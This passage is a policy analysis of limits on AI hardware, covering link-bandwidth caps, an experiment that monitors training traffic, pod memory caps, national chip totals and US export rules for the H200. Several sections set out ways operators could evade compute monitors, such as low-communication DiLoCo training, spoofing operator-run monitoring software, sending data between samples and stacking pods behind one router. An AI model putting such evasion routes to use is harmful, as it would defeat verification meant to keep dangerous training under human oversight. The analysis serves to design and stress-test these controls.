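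Pods do not prevent training that fits inside one of them. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months, and a single GB200 rack in a little over five. Slow links could therefore block a run of 10²⁶ operations while leaving MIRI's lower ban easy to break. The MIRI draft does not depend on slow links to enforce that ban. It would let its technical body restrict links inside facilities that inspectors already monitor, along with chip speed, memory bandwidth and arithmetic precision.

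### An experiment on two servers

Until July 2026, most of the support for link limits came from calculation. That month, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on real hardware in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They rented two servers connected by a single 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. Each server had two of NVIDIA's older A100 chips and ran a small program that recorded how much data crossed the link. The researchers compared the traffic from training with the traffic from serving users.

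For training, they used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and a small "mixture of experts" model, in which only part of the network handles each token. For inference, they generated text with the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, images with Stable Diffusion XL, and five-second videos with Wan2.2.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
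| Low-communication training | No traffic for long periods, then bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Generating images, one every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 kB/s |

Ordinary training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as generating text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 MB/s, which is above the traffic from all their inference workloads and far below the traffic from training. Generating images came closest to the limit. Generating video stayed further below it because each clip takes so much computation that the server sends data only occasionally.

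The MIRI definition's threshold of 25 Gbit/s is about 3.1 GB/s, slightly more than the average traffic in these training runs. The models were small, but chips with links just below the threshold could evidently do some training together. The threshold identifies data-centre networking, but a limit meant to prevent joint training has to be thousands of times lower.

The low-communication run was an attempt to evade the monitor using DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains its own copy of the model and the copies exchange corrections only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run because its bursts of hundreds of megabytes per second were very different from text inference traffic.

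Such a run is easier to detect than to prevent. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a hard cap of 1 MB/s to stop forbidden training from finishing in a reasonable time, and the arithmetic supports this for ordinary training. Ten terabytes would take about 116 days to transfer at that rate, compared with less than an hour and a half at 2 GB/s. But the 100 gigabytes of the DiLoCo run would take only 28 hours. If that run otherwise took about as long as the ordinary one, the cap would slow it roughly twentyfold, well short of the hundredfold target. An alarm that brings inspectors to the site may therefore be more useful against this method than the cap.

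The limit of 1 MB/s also suits the test bed better than a real data centre. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a pod of 72 modern chips serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, would exchange about 1.4 MB/s of text with the outside world, so it would exceed the limit in normal use. Training the same model would need on the order of 100 GB/s, so a much higher cap could still prevent training, but regulators would have to set it according to the size of the pod and the kind of service it provides.

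Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own prototype "trivially spoofable". The monitor is software running on the operator's machines, so a dishonest operator could change the figures it reports. It samples traffic every 15 seconds, so a program could transmit unseen between samples, although a second alarm on the hourly total would catch large transfers. It also watches only the connections used in the test. Concurrent work by Amodo, which prototyped bandwidth limits using programmable network processors, may lead to a version that does not depend on trusting the operator. The software version has the advantages that engineers would need only a few weeks to install it and that it reveals how much data moves without revealing the contents.

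They did not test reinforcement learning, which is a serious omission because most of that work is inference. Separate pods could generate the model's attempts at a task and send them out as text, well within any cap that allows normal service. One pod could then do the learning, if the model's training fits there. The remaining obstacle is sending the updated weights to the other pods. Llama 3.1 405B has 810 gigabytes of weights, so each update would take more than nine days at 1 MB/s but less than two hours at 125 MB/s.

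Honest operators need to move weights too. In the experiment, loading a model before inference exceeded the 1 MB/s limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing infrequent bursts, or passing all weights through a server that the inspectors trust and that confirms the model is permitted. Allowing bursts is cheaper, but it would also let updated weights through during reinforcement learning. The trusted server would prevent that, but it would give inspectors some control over a company's most valuable files.

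They also left out methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights, which produce less traffic. And tests on four chips running small models cannot show what traffic looks like in a production cluster, where developers split models across dozens of chips in several ways at once.

### Capping a pod's memory, storage and links together

Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo normally rely on each site holding a complete copy of the model it is training. A 2026 design, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, is meant to make that impossible by capping a pod's memory, fast storage and external link together. The limit on the link would then not have to prevent this kind of training on its own.

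Lucid's reference pod is one GB200 rack with 30.5 terabytes of fast memory, including 13.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and 4 terabytes of fast storage. That is enough to serve a model of 6 trillion weights, which is Lucid's estimate for Anthropic's Fable. An operator who secretly wanted to train a model ten times larger would need 480 terabytes for the weights and their running records, even at 8 bytes per weight, a low figure for training. The operator would have to split each copy of the model across at least 16 pods, so data would cross the slow links between pods at every training step instead of once every few hundred steps.

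The design caps each pod's external link at 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s), averaged over a minute, which is 125 times the limit in the two-server experiment. Lucid set the cap by adding up the heaviest legitimate use, including many images, and at least doubling the total. A router would also send each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod, so a pod holding one part of the model could not reliably reach the pod holding the next.

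Lucid estimates the slowdown as

slowdown = τ × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × β).

Here τ is the number of tokens per second a pod could process in normal training, S is the number of parts into which the operator has split the model, and b is the data each token carries from one part to the next. The factor of two accounts for the forward and backward passes of training. The fraction f is the share of pods that hold the part needed next, and β is the cap on the link. With τ at 12,000, 16 parts, b compressed to about 8 kilobytes, f at roughly 1/16 and β at 125 MB/s, the slowdown is about 370, so each pod would process about 32 tokens per second.

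The formula shows why bandwidth and memory should be capped together. Doubling the bandwidth β halves the slowdown, but doubling a pod's memory cuts it to about a quarter, because the operator needs half as many parts and each part is present in twice as many pods. An operator would therefore gain more from smuggling in memory than from smuggling in the same proportion of bandwidth, so Lucid recommends that inspectors check storage as well as cables.

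The estimate deserves some caution because Lucid has not yet built or attacked the system, and it says an AI model's research tool generated the analysis. The calculation also takes the rack's speed as 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which is NVIDIA's figure for arithmetic that skips zeros. The rack's speed on dense arithmetic is half that, which would reduce the slowdown to a factor of about 185. The forbidden run would take just as long, since the links limit its speed, but an honest run would take longer than the calculation assumes.

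The router is a bigger weakness. If the operator decides which pods sit behind which router, it can fill a group with only pods that hold the same part of the model. Random delivery within that group then does no harm, and Lucid calculates that the slowdown could fall as low as 25. It proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. Moving the parts back into place after each reshuffle would take 30 to 70 hours per pod over the capped links.

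These protections would burden honest operators. Random routing means that the next message in a conversation usually reaches a pod with no record of the earlier ones, so the whole conversation has to be sent and processed again. Pods could no longer search the web or run code, so developers would have to move those functions to outside machines. Lucid considers this manageable for ordinary text services but much more disruptive for research.

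The protection is also weaker for smaller models. A model of 12 trillion weights, twice the size the pod is designed to serve, would need 96 terabytes for training and would fit in four pods instead of 16. For models that can train within a single pod, and for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning within one, Lucid proposes a later phase in which inspectors rerun samples of the declared work and compare the results.

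## The case for limiting a country's total

A national total closes the main gap in per-chip and per-cluster limits, because a country cannot get around it by adding permitted chips or dividing them among more sites. It also lets each country choose its own hardware and layout.

Governments that fear each other have reason to watch a country's total computing power rather than any one machine. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue that more computing power lets a country do more research, serve more customers with its AI products and give its government more influence over how AI develops. They define a country's total as its stock of AI processors, each weighted by its effectiveness, and estimate that the American total is 9 to 12 times the Chinese one.

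### Ratios between the United States and China

Few people have proposed a ceiling on a whole country's AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. Those thresholds apply to training runs and processing speed, not to a country's total hardware.

National totals are common in arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties as precedents, although their draft sets no national ceiling on chips. National totals are easier to apply to warships and missiles because they are large and few. The naval treaty, for example, listed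 by name the ships each party had to scrap.

The proposals for chips are American and concern export policy. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to the Commerce Secretary proposing that the United States limit China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's. The total would include both Chinese-made and imported chips, and officials would approve or refuse each export according to how much computing power it added. Moolenaar thought that earlier controls had focused on particular kinds of chip and neglected the total, which risked "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

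Moolenaar's later bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, went further. The discussion draft of April 2026 would have officials presume against any export that took "adversary AI hardware" above 5 per cent of the hardware in the United States. They would apply the test separately to processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory, which makes this the only joint national limit among these proposals. China would share the 5 per cent with Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. If Phillips-Robins and Tan are right about the current balance, China alone already has 8 to 11 per cent of the American total, so the clause would immediately be a near-ban on exports.

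Phillips-Robins and Tan want a looser ratio, of about 8 or 9 to 1. They assume the Trump administration will sell chips to China, and they think its existing cap, half of a chip's US sales, is probably too generous. A fixed ratio would partly restore the policy from before 2022, when American officials generally sought a lead of one or two generations in important technologies. The Biden administration then set out to keep "as large of a lead as possible", in the words of its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan.

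None of these proposals calls for parity, and the SCALE Act draft makes it US policy to prevent any adversary from approaching it. China would have little reason to sign a treaty that fixed its disadvantage at 10 to 1. The United States would therefore impose the American ratios by refusing to sell, which limits only imports. If Chinese factories alone took the country past the cap, the United States could stop its exports but could not reduce the Chinese total.

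A ratio also lets both totals grow. If the United States doubled its hardware, China could double its own. That is acceptable to a government worried about the balance of power, but anyone who fears the most capable models, regardless of who trains them, needs an absolute limit.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The one detailed official attempt at absolute numbers is BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the last week of the Biden administration. It divided the world into three groups. Companies in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could generally get advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. China and the other countries under a US arms embargo remained almost completely shut out. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million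 TPP, to last through 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of approval until a country had used its allocation, and refuse them afterwards. It could double the allocation for a government that gave assurances about protecting the chips.

The allocation was the same for every country in the group, whatever its population. Iceland would have had one H100-equivalent for every eight people, and India one for every 29,000.

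Several kinds of purchase did not count towards a country's allocation, including small orders under the Low Processing Performance exception. Companies could also apply to become "validated end users" by meeting security standards. A national validation gave a company its own allocation in each country where it operated. A universal validation, open only to companies from the United States and its listed allies, set limits as shares instead of amounts. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that companies with either validation did not draw on the host country's allocation.

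| Who could receive the chips | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Counted towards the country's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All licensed buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | Yes |
| The same buyers, after a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion | Up to 99,700 | Yes |
| One customer using the small-order exception, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | No |
| One nationally validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | No |
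| One nationally validated company in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,700 | No |
| One universally validated company in one country | 7 per cent of the company's worldwide total | Varies | No |

These exemptions could easily have exceeded the allocation. Ten customers buying the maximum under the small-order exception in each of the three years would have acquired about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the allocation. Two nationally validated companies could have added 639,000 by 2027. An American company with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put 70,000 of them in the same country if it kept at least half of its total in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the listed allies combined.

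The 790 million was thus a limit on buyers whom BIS had not vetted. This fits the agency's stated purpose of reducing the risk that chips would leak to embargoed countries and encouraging companies to meet its security conditions. A tight national allocation gave companies a reason to seek validation and governments a reason to negotiate. The principal rival got no allocation, so the limit was never a way of balancing rivals.

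The claim that nobody can escape a total by adding chips is true only of chips that the total counts, and this total left out many, even among unvetted buyers. It counted only exports from January 2025 onward, so it excluded chips that a country already owned and any it bought from Huawei. It also counted only chips above the main US control threshold, which excluded the H20, at 2,368 TPP. A country could have imported 334,000 H20s, with as much combined arithmetic speed as its whole allocation, without using any of that allocation.

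A national total does not prevent a government from pooling its allocation at one site. Under the framework, a government that pooled 49,900 H100s and ran them at 40 per cent of rated speed could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about 59 days. The same rule treated models trained on that many operations as dangerous enough to require a licence to export their weights. The allocation may still have served its purpose, because BIS expected unvetted buyers to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier", and the frontier was moving quickly.

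No country ever reached its ceiling. In May 2025, as the compliance date approached, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and US partners and allies. Most of the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it. BIS kept the worldwide scope of its authority over chips made abroad with American technology, which a future administration would need to bring allocations back. The framework is a worked example of how to design national limits, but it provides no evidence of how buyers would have behaved under them.

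### A fixed total and improving chips

A ceiling set in TPP allows fewer chips as each chip gets faster. The allocation that covered 49,900 H100s would cover 277 of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, which contain about 20,000 chips. If the speed of leading chips doubles every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a ceiling equal to 50,000 of the best chips at the start of 2025 would equal fewer than 12,000 of the best chips three years later.

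The country would not lose any computing power, because 20,000 GB200 chips are as fast as 49,900 H100s, but it would fall behind everybody whose total was growing. The framework built this in by raising the allocation for a nationally validated company eightfold between early 2025 and 2027 while keeping the allocation for a country fixed. BIS designed the company schedule to stay about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. A country's allocation started a quarter larger than one validated company's and ended at less than a sixth of it.

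A ceiling on the number of chips has the opposite fault, since 50,000 chips provide more computing power with every generation. *The US Must Win the AI Race*, from the House Select Committee on China, recommends that agreements on American chips abroad specify aggregate computing power instead of a number of chips per year. Of the two, TPP is the better unit for keeping the limit where negotiators set it. Negotiators would still have to decide how often to revise the limit, and BIS gave no figures beyond 2027.

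The framework counted only TPP, so its national total did not jointly limit arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth. NVIDIA's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so a country that spent its allocation on H200s would have had 76 per cent more memory and 43 per cent more bandwidth than one that bought H100s. BIS knew that bandwidth was important, and in the same document it told officials to consider it when reviewing the weaker chips that exporters could sell to China after notifying the agency.

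The SCALE Act draft avoids this gap by measuring processing power, interconnect and memory separately, but its definition of AI hardware shares the framework's other weakness. The definition covers only chips in the existing export-control classes and any others that the Commerce Secretary adds by regulation, so chips like the H20 would count only if the Secretary added them.

### Hardware in one country and users in another

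Suppose an American company owns 10,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents all of them to a Chinese company. The chips could count towards Malaysia's total because they are located there, towards America's because an American company owns them, or towards China's because a Chinese company uses them. A per-chip limit doesn't require the parties to decide which country's total the chips count towards, but they can't calculate national totals until they do.

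The Diffusion Framework mostly counted by location but took some account of use. Buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the allied group enough capacity to train a model above its 10²⁶ threshold. Moolenaar's letter of August 2025 also counted by location, adding up chips made in China and chips sold into it, and dealt with cloud access separately. By April 2026, the SCALE Act draft used a wider definition that counted everything installed in the adversary countries plus everything their companies could access elsewhere, including remotely. The percentage had by then fallen from 10 to 5.

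The draft treats the two sides differently. The American figure includes only hardware that is in the United States and intended for use there. The 10,000 H100s in Malaysia would therefore count for China and not for the United States, and an American company that moved its machines abroad would reduce how much hardware officials could let China have. If Chinese investors hold more than 10 per cent of a firm in Singapore, the draft also treats that firm as an adversary company and counts the hardware it uses. A government can choose such definitions for its own licensing policy, but a treaty partner would probably demand the same test for both sides.

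For a long time, US export law considered only where hardware was located. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, a view it repeated in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that no one could have shipped to it in China without a licence.

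BIS narrowed that freedom in November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

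The rule gives "significant" a number. According to Morrison Foerster, it means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, at one data centre or across "linked" data centres:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s.

Data centres count as linked if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 758 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold is low enough to cover any serious attempt at a frontier model in one place, but high enough to exclude ordinary small cloud customers. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

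This rule determines whose hardware it is for one purpose, but does not add up the total for a country. If a hundred unlinked data centres each provided 750 H100s to Chinese companies, none would cross the threshold, although together they would supply 75,000, 50% more than the Diffusion Framework allowed for all of a country's unvetted buyers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule would treat those sites as one.

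The rule's requirements also depend on how the chips are used and where they are located. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. A separate provision requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this provision if they file monthly reports.

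The argument for counting by user is that a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one. In a June 2026 statement from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar gave a legal reason for considering where a company is headquartered. He said that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to China's national security laws. The chips' location still matters, because a government can seize or switch off machines on its own territory, so chips that China rents in Malaysia would be worth less to it in a crisis than chips in Shanghai. Moolenaar's committee applies similar reasoning to American hardware and wants no more than 49 per cent of US capacity overseas.

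Counting chips by user also requires accounting for how long each user has them. A company that rents 16,000 H100s for a week gets about as much computation as one that rents 307 for a year, but its peak chip count is 52 times as high. Counting by location avoids this problem because chips rarely move, while cloud customers can change by the hour.

### Small margins and uncertain totals

The main objection to a national limit is that nobody can be sure of a country's total, because every chip that inspectors miss makes the count too low. Phillips-Robins and Tan, who favour a ratio, list what analysts would have to estimate: the chips China already has, what its factories can produce, legal imports, smuggling, and how long different kinds of chips last.

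A ratio magnifies these errors. If the American total is U, the present ratio is r to 1 and the target is R to 1, the United States can let China add

U × (1/R − 1/r).

With a target of 8 to 1, permitted exports come to 1.4 per cent of the American total if the present ratio is 9 to 1, and 4.2 per cent if it is 12 to 1. They therefore differ by a factor of three across the range that Phillips-Robins and Tan consider likely. Under Moolenaar's 10 to 1, China would already be over the limit if the present ratio is 9 to 1, but could still import chips if it is 12 to 1.

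Moolenaar would have intelligence agencies produce a new estimate each year. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are suited to this commercial work, and point out that an error in an annual estimate would affect a year's orders for chips that stay in use for several more years. They would have officials decide in advance whether selling too many chips or too few is the greater danger, and choose a stricter ratio if it is too many. A government can do that when it controls its own exports, but under a treaty the other side would have its own estimate and its own view of which error is worse.

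## The case for limits at several levels at once

Supporters of combining levels point out that each limit fails in a different way. A buyer can get around a per-chip limit by using more chips and a per-cluster limit by using more clusters, while a national limit fails when chips go uncounted. A buyer who gets around one limit may still run into another. Errors in the national count therefore do less damage if the other limits still hold.

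### Dividing the work

In a combined scheme, chip criteria would determine which hardware counts, cluster rules would determine which sites inspectors watch, and a national limit would cap the total amount of counted hardware. Information gathered at one level would also be useful at the others. If a country has bought 50,000 counted chips and its registered sites hold 42,000, inspectors know to look for the other 8,000.

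A second limit helps most when it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose two checks each miss half of all violations. If the misses are unrelated, a quarter of violations escape both. But if both checks rely on the same report from the buyer, one false report defeats both. A smuggled chip at a secret site is missing from both the national count and the register of clusters, so only a limit on what the chip itself can do still applies to it.

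### The H200 rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is an example of layered limits. It took effect on 15 January 2026 and opened the H200 to case-by-case licensing for exports from the United States to China and Macau. Exporters must meet a list of conditions, but the rule is still looser than the earlier policy, under which the agency presumed that it would refuse license applications.

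A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Under the 2022 rule, a chip only had to fall below one of two limits. The H200 reaches about three-quarters of each current limit. The bandwidth figure covers all traffic between the chip and its working memory, wherever on the board that memory sits. It must include any memory traffic that the maker leaves out of the interconnect figure, so makers can't lower it by relabelling a connection. Exporters must also report interconnect bandwidth, the size of the memory packaged with the chip, and peak power, but the rule doesn't cap them.

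Under the quantity condition, the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may be no more than half of the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from its first US shipment to the date of the application. If American customers have received 1.7 million H200s, China's allowance is 850,000. This condition closes a gap in chip limits. Nvidia designed the H20 for China alone, and a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero.

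An independent laboratory must check every shipment before export, though it may test a sample that it chooses from each batch. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in the buyer or seller. It confirms that the chips' speed, memory bandwidth, interconnect and memory size do not exceed the figures in the application. Chips tested in the United States also pass through American customs, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on H200s and on AMD's comparable MI325X.

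Several conditions concern what happens after the sale. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens customers, and list the intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other countries. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without the agency's permission. The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers.

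None of these conditions limits the size of a cluster. The quantity condition also does not set a full national limit, because it applies to each product separately and excludes chips that China makes itself or bought under earlier rules.

### How many chips the rule allows

The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of 787,000 to one million H200s. The upper figure would be about four times China's own output of AI chips in 2026, measured by computing power. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the ceiling at about 890,000 H200-equivalents, or a little over twice Chinese output. The two roughly agree on the ceiling and differ mainly on how much China can produce. CNAS estimated Chinese output at 390,000 H200-equivalents by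 averaging two published forecasts, both of which it called very uncertain.

CNAS assumed that the agency would license only the two models subject to the tariff. If it licensed every eligible model, the separate allowances would add up to 2.3 million H200-equivalents. Even the lower ceiling would allow a cluster with about twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre at the end of 2025.

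### Licences and deliveries by late 2026

Chip makers asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US licensing agency approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 and reports that the agency's tables of 11 May are labelled "Approved, not shipped". The largest single approvals were for 75,000 chips.

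The number approved is close to CNAS's overall ceiling, but that ceiling is the sum of separate limits for each product. At least 300,000 of the approved chips were AMD's. If they were MI325Xs, they far exceeded half of American purchases, because CNAS estimated AMD's sales of that model by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 97,000 H200s. They may have been another model, or CNAS's estimate may be too low. CNAS also points out that the administration can approve exports above the threshold, because the rule states a policy and does not bind the government.

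Far fewer chips reached Chinese users. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). The next month, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries that Beijing had allowed. Each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

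Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is at most about 89,000 chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Those would be worth $16 billion at the same price, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, so tens of thousands were probably in use on the mainland.

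Beijing's import policy has therefore held back deliveries more than the American cap has. Chinese officials want companies to rely less on American technology and to use Chinese processors for inference. Nobody has yet seen how the 50 per cent condition works when a seller reaches it and still has willing buyers.

### A share of another country's purchases

A fixed ceiling changes only when governments change it, whereas the H200 rule raises China's ceiling by one chip for every two eligible chips sold in the United States. The table compares this rule with a hypothetical fixed ceiling of 850,000 H200-equivalents on all US exports to China.

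| Event | Fixed ceiling | Half of US purchases of each eligible product |
|---|---|---|
| US customers buy another 200,000 H200s | Unchanged | Rises by 100,000 H200s |
| US customers switch to chips above the chip limit | Unchanged | Stops rising |
| US customers scrap old H200s | Unchanged | Unchanged, because past shipments still count |
| The US makes the GB300 eligible after US customers have bought 5 million | Unchanged | Rises by 2.5 million GB300s |

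American customers have largely switched away from H100s and H200s. According to the Institute for Progress, combined sales fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace, the ceiling for these chips would rise by at most 11,500 a quarter. IAPS, using Nvidia's 2024 production, expected it to rise by 150,000 a quarter at first. Because the chip limit confines the relative ceiling to products that Americans have nearly stopped buying, that ceiling is now almost fixed. CNAS notes that if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed, the American lead will widen.

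That effect would disappear if the government raised the chip limit to admit newer models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* calculated that applying the same formula to the GB300, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, could allow sales of 2.5 million chips. Those chips would increase the computing power China installs in 2027 by more than 1,000 per cent, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. The relative ceiling gives each new model its own allowance, whereas under a fixed ceiling in TPP each GB300 would use up more of the allowance than an H200.

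A relative ceiling is convenient for an exporting country, because its agency can calculate the allowance from sellers' records without estimating everything China owns. It would be harder to put in a treaty, because China's allowance would depend on American purchases and on sales figures supplied by American companies. A seller could also raise the allowance by discounting old chips in the United States.

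### The case against layering

Each additional level of limits brings more terms to dispute. The introduction to the H200 rule states the quantity condition in units of product, while the binding text states it in total processing performance (TPP). The two measures give the same result when the chips are identical, but the results differ if a maker sells versions that run at different speeds. The summary also requires a chip to have been on sale in the United States when the agency published the rule, a condition that the binding text does not repeat. Even specialists can misread such a rule. The Council on Foreign Relations, for example, presents the two chip thresholds as alternatives, although a chip must meet both.

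Careful drafting would remove most of these problems, and levels can share definitions, as the H200 rule does by using TPP to measure both speed and quantity. A dispute about one level also doesn't have to suspend the others. For example, a disagreement over whether an order takes factory capacity from American customers doesn't affect a chip's speed as measured in a laboratory.

Exemptions are a more serious problem, because the quantity condition does not count chips that need no licence. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported orders for over three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, which Nvidia can sell to China without a licence. Chips outside the main controls must have a TPP below 4,800, so three million of these cards could have the arithmetic speed of up to 909,000 H100s, about as much as the whole H200 allowance.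 The rule would allow all of these sales, but short supply will keep most of the cards from reaching buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*.

When a buyer must meet every limit, adding another can only reduce what the buyer may have. Exemptions add up when passing one test excuses a buyer from another, as it did for validated companies under the AI Diffusion Framework. The H200 rule has a similar clause, under which the new licensing policy overrides the presumption of denial if an application fits more than one policy. Drafters can leave out such clauses, and they can start counting chips at a speed well below the one at which they start refusing them.

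Compliance costs are hard to judge from the official figures. The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application, which can hardly include arranging laboratory tests and investigating a customer's security. Still, only a few chip makers and large buyers bear these costs, and sampling keeps the testing manageable. The expense is probably small for products sold in lots of 75,000 at $27,000 each.

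The burden on the government may matter more, since it has to check every layer. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Bureau had lost 101 employees, or 19 per cent of its staff, and that approvals for chip makers were taking months. Kessler was insisting on examining nearly every application personally. He had also pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. An agency in that condition might do better with one limit that it can check than with five.

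The last objection is that weak layers make a policy look safer than it is. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the restrictions create "a false sense of security". IAPS argues that the Bureau has "almost zero leverage" once the chips are in China. The H200 has no remote off switch, and a company that has bought hundreds of thousands of chips in one order has little to fear from losing the next one. The Bureau would struggle to notice if a Chinese cloud company rented chips to the military or a model's weights moved across a Chinese network. It also can't see the order books that would show whether a factory had put Chinese orders ahead of American ones. The Institute for Progress found strong evidence that new H200 production would put Chinese orders first, since every 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of the faster B200s.

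These criticisms apply mainly to the promises about supply and about conduct after the sale. The chip limit and the quantity condition apply before export, while the agency can still stop a shipment, and they hold even if the buyer breaks every promise. Adding a weak layer to them does no harm unless officials approve a sale because of it. Officials can guard against this by asking whether they would still approve the sale if every promise about use were broken. To approve sales under the H200 rule, they would then have to accept that anyone in China, including the armed forces, might use about 900,000 of these chips.

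## Which substitutions each level leaves open

A buyer who hits a limit on AI hardware will try to make up the shortfall with something the limit does not cap. How well this works depends on the limit's level, which properties it covers, and whether the buyer wants to train models or run them. The example below applies one set of caps to a country, then to each chip, then to each cluster. The numbers are illustrative, and no government has proposed them.

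### One million H100-equivalents

Suppose a rule limits only a country's total computing speed, to that of one million H100s. By NVIDIA's specifications, a million H100s would have 80 million gigabytes of memory and 3.35 million terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and would draw up to 700 megawatts.

The country could fill the same ceiling with H20s, the chips Nvidia built to fit the 2023 US thresholds. Wccftech lists the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the permitted number is

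1,000,000 × 990 ÷ 148 ≈ 6.69 million.

This fleet would match the H100s in arithmetic speed and have about eight times their memory and memory bandwidth. It would draw about 2,700 megawatts, nearly four times as much as the H100s. At $12,000 a chip, it would cost about $80 billion, compared with about $31 billion for the H100s at their 2025 price.

For pre-training, the country would get little for the extra money, because memory can replace only a small part of the arithmetic. Chips that are short of memory discard the intermediate results of each pass through the model and recompute them later, which increases the arithmetic by as much as a third. More memory lets chips keep these results, but once they can keep all of them, adding memory saves no more arithmetic.

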